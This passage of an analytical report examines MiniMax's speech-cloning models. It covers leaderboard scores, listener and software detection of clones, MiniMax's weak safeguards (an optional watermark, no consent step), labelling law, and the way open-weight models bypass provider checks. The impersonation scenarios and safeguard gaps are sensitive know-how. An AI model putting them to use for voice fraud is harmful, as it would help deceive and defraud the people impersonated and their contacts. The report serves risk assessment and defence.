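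Alibaba's July 2026 paper is more useful for judging MiniMax's current product because it evaluates newly generated audio from Speech 2.8 HD. When cloning voices within one language, Speech 2.8 HD had the lowest error rate of eight systems in 9 of 16 languages, including English, German, Spanish and Vietnamese. On a set of difficult items, its similarity scores were 74.6 out of 100 in Chinese and 72.1 in English, a few points below the best open models. Because Alibaba sells one of the competing systems and developed both the test and the network that measured similarity, the good results for MiniMax are more convincing than the bad ones.

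### What a two-point lead means

MiniMax's best-known result comes from listeners. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs a website where people hear two clips of the same text, without knowing which models made them, and choose the one that sounds more natural. As its *Text to Speech Benchmarking Methodology* explains, voters can't declare a tie. The company converts the votes into Elo scores, which chess players also use. If models A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the predicted chance that a listener prefers A is

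P = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A model has a predicted 50% chance of winning a vote against one with an equal rating, 64% with a lead of 100 points and 91% with a lead of 400. Software finds the ratings that make the actual votes most probable. Adding 50 points to every rating would leave the predictions unchanged, so Artificial Analysis fixes one model at 1000 and rates the others relative to it.

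On 12 May 2025, MiniMax's new Speech-02-HD ranked first in the arena with 1153 points. OpenAI's TTS-1 HD, released in November 2023, was second with 1151. With a two-point gap, listeners would be expected to prefer MiniMax's model 50.3% of the time. The margin of error for Speech-02-HD was 24 points either way, so if OpenAI's score was exact, the true preference could have been anywhere from 47% to 54%. The votes were therefore too imprecise to show which of the two models listeners preferred.

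MiniMax-Speech led ElevenLabs' older Multilingual v2 by 37 points, which predicts that listeners would prefer it in 55.3% of comparisons. That advantage is small, but it is larger than the margin of error and was probably real at the time.

Zhang and colleagues say MiniMax topped the "public TTS Arena leaderboard", but the scores above are from Artificial Analysis. TTS Arena is a separate ranking on Hugging Face, run by a group called TTS AGI. The reseller WaveSpeedAI claims first place on both sites for a later model, Speech 2.6 HD. It seems to have reused old evidence, because the scores it quotes for OpenAI and ElevenLabs, 1151 and 1116, are exactly those of May 2025, more than five months before Speech 2.6 came out. By 7 November 2025, nine days after that release, another model led the Artificial Analysis ranking, according to Modular (2025), a company that helped to run that model.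 The claim about the Hugging Face ranking remains unconfirmed.

### Where MiniMax stands now

Scores from different dates are hard to compare. TTS-1 HD's score fell from 1151 in May 2025 to 1102 in August 2026, although nothing suggests that OpenAI made the model worse. New votes, new competitors and new test sentences all affect the scores. The last column below therefore uses only the August 2026 scores from Artificial Analysis' *Speech Arena Leaderboard*, which then had 92 models.

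| Rank | Model | Elo | Predicted preference over Speech-02-HD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Simba 3.2 | 1229 | 66.6% |
| 10 | Eleven v3 | 1173 | 59.1% |
| 11 | Speech 2.8 HD | 1172 | 59.0% |
| 18 | Speech 2.6 HD | 1132 | 53.3% |
| 24 | Speech-02-HD | 1109 | – |
| 26 | TTS-1 HD | 1102 | 49.0% |
| 29 | Multilingual v2 | 1097 | 48.3% |
| 45 | T2A-01-HD | 1061 | 43.1% |
| 82 | XTTS v2 | 914 | 24.6% |

Speech-02-HD fell in the ranking mainly because better models arrived. It was still level with TTS-1 HD, but its lead over Multilingual v2, ElevenLabs' 2023 model, had shrunk from 37 points to 12, about the margin of error for each model. The August board is better evidence than the one MiniMax advertised because the score for Speech-02-HD is based on over 4,000 samples. It gives little sign that listeners prefer the stock voices of Speech-02-HD to those of Multilingual v2.

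Each MiniMax HD version in the table beats the one before it, but competitors improved faster. Artificial Analysis ranked Speech 2.8 HD fifth in June 2026 and eleventh by August. ElevenLabs released Eleven v4 on 28 September. In *Introducing Eleven v4, our most emotive model*, Staniszewski and Dabkowski (2026) advertised its first place at Artificial Analysis, much as MiniMax had done. Eleven v4 still led on 18 November with 1341 points, according to Artificial Analysis' *Best Provider Voice Text to Speech (TTS) Models*, and MiniMax had released no newer speech model by then.

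### Why the arena doesn't measure likeness

These rankings don't measure how well MiniMax-Speech clones a voice. The August and November scores come from the provider-voice arena, where Artificial Analysis uses each company's own stock voices, normally eight per model, with American and British accents. Listeners judge whether MiniMax's narrator sounds more natural than OpenAI's. They don't compare either one to an original speaker, and a company can gain points by hiring a voice actor with a pleasant voice. The rankings also don't cover the other 31 languages that MiniMax-Speech speaks.

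The company's controlled-voice arena does involve cloning. Each model clones the same eight professional English speakers, and voters compare two clones of the same person, so that an attractive stock voice can't influence the result. But voters choose the clip they prefer without hearing the original recording, so a clone that makes a slightly hoarse speaker sound smooth could easily win.

A model can do well in listener preference tests and still make clones that don't sound much like the original speaker. In August 2026, Speech 2.8 HD and Eleven v3 were one point apart in the provider-voice arena. But when Alibaba's researchers cloned voices with both models for *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS*, ElevenLabs' clones scored 50.3 for similarity in Chinese and 48.9 in English, more than 20 points below MiniMax's. Verification networks measure likeness imperfectly, but the gap is far larger than the differences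 between most systems in that test. A better test of cloning would play listeners the original speaker first and then ask which clone sounds more like that person. TTS AGI runs a separate Voice Clone Arena on Hugging Face, but the first place that MiniMax advertised was for speech in general.

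## What does it change for voice impersonation, and what limits misuse?

The MiniMax-Speech report does not discuss misuse. The model makes voice cloning easier for impersonators as well as dubbing studios, because it needs no transcript, no training on the target speaker and no recording in the language that the clone will speak.

The most important change for impersonation is probably that the recording and the cloned speech can be in different languages. Someone who has only a Mandarin recording of a company director can use MiniMax-Speech to produce English or Spanish in the director's voice. XTTS could do this too, but in fewer languages. MiniMax-Speech also needs no transcript of the recording and no training on the speaker, but speech recognisers could already supply a transcript at almost no cost, and earlier systems didn't need that training either. Clones make more mistakes when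 they speak a different language from the recording, and a colleague who knows that the director speaks no Spanish will be suspicious.

An impersonator still needs a recording of the person being imitated, a believable story, a way to reach the victim and usually a way to collect money. Generating the voice may now be the cheapest part of the impersonation, since at Cloudflare's May 2026 price the speech in a 40-second message would cost about six cents, not counting any fee for creating the clone.

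### Can listeners tell?

In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) cloned 220 American speakers with ElevenLabs' instant cloning service. They played pairs of clips to 304 listeners and asked whether the same person was speaking in both, without mentioning AI. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, the median listener answered "same person" in 83% of trials. For two real people with similar voices, the figure was 11%, so listeners weren't just answering "same" every time.

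Another 300 listeners heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices, compared with 50% expected from guessing. Longer clips and unscripted speech made the task easier.

Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, found an even smaller difference. They made 40 clones with ElevenLabs' Multilingual v2 from about four minutes of speech per person. Fifty listeners called 58% of the clones human, and 62% of the real voices. Psychologists express this kind of result as

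d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the share of real voices that listeners call human, F is the share of clones that they call human, and z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. Here d′ is 0.305 − 0.202, or about 0.1, and a score of 0 would mean that listeners couldn't tell the two apart at all. In a second experiment, which mixed in artificial voices with no human original, the shares were 70% and 72%. The researchers had removed breaths and background noise from all the clips, which may have taken away useful clues.

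For *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (2026), Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues played the same clips to 172 people aged 18 to 30, who got 53.95% right. Their confidence was almost unrelated to their accuracy, averaging 3.83 on a five-point scale for right answers and 3.74 for wrong ones. People who reported listening for breathing did slightly better, even though Lavan and colleagues had cut the breaths out.

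*Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) tested a situation closer to real fraud by playing listeners 16 excerpts from simulated scam calls. On average, they did worse than chance at telling whether a voice was AI. They relied on hesitations, pauses and emotion, which current systems can imitate.

Listeners did somewhat better in the largest of these studies, *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026), which collected 35,532 judgments from 1,768 players of an online game and covered 138 synthesis systems. Players recognised 71.2% of the fakes overall, but only 61.3% of those from commercial services such as ElevenLabs and Resemble AI. (Müller also works for Resemble AI.) They recognised 64.1% of real recordings, down from 72.7% in a similar game in 2021, while the rate for fakes had hardly changed from 72.9%.

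Players were worse at telling real speech from fake in 2026 than in 2021. Applying the formula above to the overall percentages gives a d′ of about 1.21 in 2021 and 0.92 in 2026. Müller and Choong conclude that people haven't become worse at hearing fakes, only more suspicious of real speech. But listeners who had only become more suspicious would also have caught more fakes, and these caught slightly fewer. Some of the change may come from the real recordings, because the 2026 game used collections that didn't exist in 2021.

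| Study | Synthetic voices | Real voices recognised (%) | Synthetic voices recognised (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues | ElevenLabs clones | 67.4 | 60.8 |
| Lavan and colleagues, clones only | ElevenLabs clones | 62 | 42 |
| Lavan and colleagues, mixed voices | ElevenLabs clones | 72 | 30 |
| Ivory and colleagues | The same ElevenLabs clones | 56.5 | 51.4 |
| Müller and Choong | Commercial services | 64.1 | 61.3 |

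The studies of ElevenLabs clones apply to MiniMax only by analogy. The analogy seems fair, since MiniMax-Speech scored higher for similarity than Multilingual v2.

It is less clear how well the results apply to a real phone call. These listeners were judging strangers' voices, and a mother might notice something wrong with her son's voice that a stranger would miss. But most of the listeners knew that some voices were fake, and they weren't frightened or in a hurry. Ivory and colleagues expect people to detect fewer fakes when nobody has warned them.

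Practice doesn't seem to help people detect AI voices much. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* found that brief training changed listeners' brain responses but didn't make them better at telling AI voices from real ones. In Müller and Choong's game, which revealed the answer after every clip, accuracy was 67% in the first five rounds and 71% among people who had played more than 15, but the later figure may be higher because weaker players quit sooner. Hanging up and calling the person back on a known number is a safer check than judging the voice by ear.

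### Fraud cases, and why the tool stays unknown

Official statistics show that impersonation is common, but not how much of it involves cloned voices. Americans reported losing $2.95 billion to impostor scams in 2024, according to the US Federal Trade Commission. That total includes losses to scams conducted by email, by text message and by callers using their own voices.

In February 2025, fraudsters posing as Italy's defence minister, Guido Crosetto, phoned wealthy business people and asked for money to free kidnapped journalists. Investigators suspected the callers had used a cloned voice. Massimo Moratti, a former owner of the football club Inter Milan, sent nearly €1 million, which police later froze. In June, according to a US State Department cable, someone used AI to imitate Secretary of State Marco Rubio and contacted at least five people, including three foreign ministers, through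 the messaging app Signal.

Public accounts of these two cases don't name the software, and none links it to MiniMax. The software is known in an earlier case that Barrington and colleagues describe. In January 2024, tens of thousands of Democratic voters received a call in President Biden's voice telling them not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. Steven Kramer, a political consultant, arranged the calls, and a magician made the audio with ElevenLabs for $150. US regulators fined Kramer $6 million, and the telecoms company that carried the calls paid $1 million. A New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer of the criminal charges in June 2025.

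Investigators rarely identify the service that generated a cloned voice. Victims seldom record the call, phone lines strip out much of the acoustic detail, and police usually learn more by tracing the payments. A provider could search its own logs, but investigators first have to work out which provider to ask. *MultiAPI Spoof* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) addresses that problem with a collection of about 230 hours of synthetic speech from 30 online services and models, and sets researchers the task of tracing each clip to its source.

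### What MiniMax checks

MiniMax's cloning service takes between 10 seconds and 5 minutes of audio, according to its documentation, *Voice Clone*. Customers can add a second clip of under 8 seconds with its transcript to make the clone closer to the original voice, which corresponds to one-shot cloning in the MiniMax-Speech report. Customers whose accounts lack permission to clone get an error code and are told to check their "account verification status", so MiniMax appears to verify at least some accounts, but the documentation doesn't explain what this involves.

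The service can also check the words spoken in the recording, though this is optional. The customer supplies the expected text, a speech recogniser transcribes the recording, and the service rejects the request if the similarity between the two texts is below a threshold, which is 0.7 out of 1 by default.

This check could help an app that asks each user to read a new sentence aloud, because an old recording of someone else would fail. But it compares words, not voices. The app developer also chooses the text and whether to run the check at all, so it does little to limit misuse by the developer.

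The watermark option is weaker than its name suggests. It is off by default. When a customer turns it on, it adds a tone to the end of the preview clip that the service returns with a new voice, so anyone who stops listening early won't hear it. The setting doesn't cover speech that the customer later generates with the voice.

MiniMax screens input for pornography, advertising, abuse, violence and other prohibited content, but its list has no category for impersonation. In the cloning process MiniMax describes, the user uploads a recording, optionally adds an example, then creates and uses the voice, with no step for getting the speaker's consent. MiniMax can still forbid unauthorised cloning in its contracts and close violators' accounts, but it can usually act only after the speech has been generated.

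Customers can also use the model through other companies, whose checks may differ. Alibaba Cloud's *MiniMax voice cloning HTTP API* has the same audio limits and the same watermark, also off by default, but doesn't list the spoken-text check.

ElevenLabs has a stronger check for its professional cloning service. The speaker must read a displayed text aloud, and software compares that reading with the uploaded recordings. This ties consent to the voice's owner, though a good enough clone might pass the check. The company's instant cloning service has been easier to use without the speaker's participation. In 2024, Lavan and colleagues used it to clone the voices of 40 people from a public archive of recordings, and none of those people had to take part.

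### Can software catch the clones?

*A Data-Centric Approach to Generalizable Speech Deepfake Detection* (Huang, Mao and Qian, 2025) provides the best direct evidence on MiniMax. The researchers generated 5,000 clips from each of nine commercial services, half in English and half in Chinese, and compared an earlier detector with two of their own. The table covers four of the services and includes only the larger of the two new detectors.

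| Service | Caught by the earlier detector (%) | Caught by the new detector (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 99.54 | 99.98 |
| ElevenLabs | 81.90 | 86.30 |
| MiniMax | 76.48 | 91.94 |
| Qwen3 | 39.88 | 87.32 |

The new detector was trained on audio from a wider variety of synthesis systems, which helped more than adding hours of audio from the same systems. It still missed about one in twelve MiniMax clips overall, and one in eight in English. The clips used 41 of MiniMax's stock voices, so the result may not hold for cloned voices.

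These percentages also don't measure false alarms, because every clip in this test was synthetic. Suppose one call in a thousand uses a clone, and a detector catches 92% of clones but wrongly flags 2% of real callers. Out of 100,000 calls, it would catch 92 clones and flag 1,998 real callers, so about one alarm in 23 would be correct. A bank could use such a detector to choose which calls need another check, but not to determine which callers are impostors.

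Detectors can score much better on other tests. *SpeechFake* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) contains over three million fake clips from 30 open tools and 10 commercial services, and reserves the commercial clips for testing. On those clips, detectors trained on text-to-speech had equal error rates of 0.2% and 0.5%. (The equal error rate is the error rate at the setting where a detector misses fakes as often as it flags real speech.) Detectors trained only on audio from vocoders, the networks that turn acoustic features into sound, had rates of 24% and 27%. These rates combine all ten services and are not broken down by company.

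*RVCBench* (2026) shows that how well detectors catch cloned speech depends heavily on which model produced it. One widely used detector, AASIST, had an equal error rate of 3.3% on Fish Audio S2 and 57% on CosyVoice, which is worse than chance. So a detector's average score is a poor predictor of how well it will work on an unseen model.

Researchers studying MiniMax in particular can use Ballesteros (2025), *TTS/V2V Audio Deepfake Dataset*, which has 643 Spanish and English clips from the company's platform, 603 generated from text and 40 converted from one voice to another. It reports no detector results. It also contains no real speech, so researchers need to add recordings of real speech to measure false alarms.

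### What the law requires

China's labelling measures for AI-generated content took effect on 1 September 2025. They require providers of synthetic speech to add both a label people can notice, such as a spoken notice or a rhythmic signal, and a hidden label in the file's metadata. Alibaba Cloud calls MiniMax's watermark an "audio rhythm marker", which matches one of the permitted forms.

The measures also let a provider supply audio without the audible label if the user asks for it and accepts responsibility for labelling. The provider must then keep records for at least six months. This may be why MiniMax offers the tone as an option. Separate Chinese rules, in force since January 2023, require providers of voice-editing tools to remind users to get consent from the person whose voice they edit. Both sets of rules apply to services offered in mainland China, so they may not protect someone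 whose voice a foreign customer clones through MiniMax's international site.

The EU AI Act applies to foreign companies that offer their systems in the EU. Its transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026. Providers must mark synthetic audio so that software can detect it, though an amendment gave systems already on the market until 2 December to comply. Organisations and professionals who publish deepfakes must disclose that the content is artificial, with lighter duties for art and satire. An optional tone on preview clips wouldn't satisfy the marking duty by itself, but MiniMax may add other marks that its cloning documentation doesn't mention.

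A fraudster will ignore a duty to disclose. The duty to mark generated audio could do more, because the provider can add the mark automatically. But it only helps if phone companies, banks or messaging apps check for the mark, and if the mark survives transmission over a phone line.

### Do open models make these controls pointless?

People can avoid MiniMax's checks by downloading a cloning model instead. Alibaba has published the weights of Qwen3-TTS, which scored higher for similarity than MiniMax-Speech. Zyphra has done the same with ZONOS2, a predecessor of ZONOS3-Mini. Someone who runs such a model on their own computer needs no account, leaves no logs with a provider and can skip any watermark the software adds.

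An individual can clone a voice without a laboratory. In *Custom Voices With Qwen3-TTS* (October 2026), the programmer Armin Ronacher described cloning his own voice from 28 seconds of a conference talk while making a game with his children. Although the recording wasn't ideal, he found the result "halfway convincing" and thought it could fool a grandmother over a bad phone line.

Stricter checks at MiniMax wouldn't stop an organised gang with a competent programmer, but many impersonators aren't like that. The magician who made the Biden call used a hosted service that cost as little as $5 a month, although open cloning models such as Tortoise and XTTS were already available. People often choose the easiest tool, so making it harder to misuse will put some of them off. A hosted service also leaves records that can help identify its users, and its owner can tighten the rules later, whereas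 nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded.

A live consent check would be worth having even if it didn't stop every fraudster. Honest customers would only have to read aloud for a minute, though MiniMax would need to make exceptions for people who can no longer speak and want their old voice back. The company already has a speech recogniser to check the words and speaker-verification software to compare the voices, which are most of the parts the check would need.
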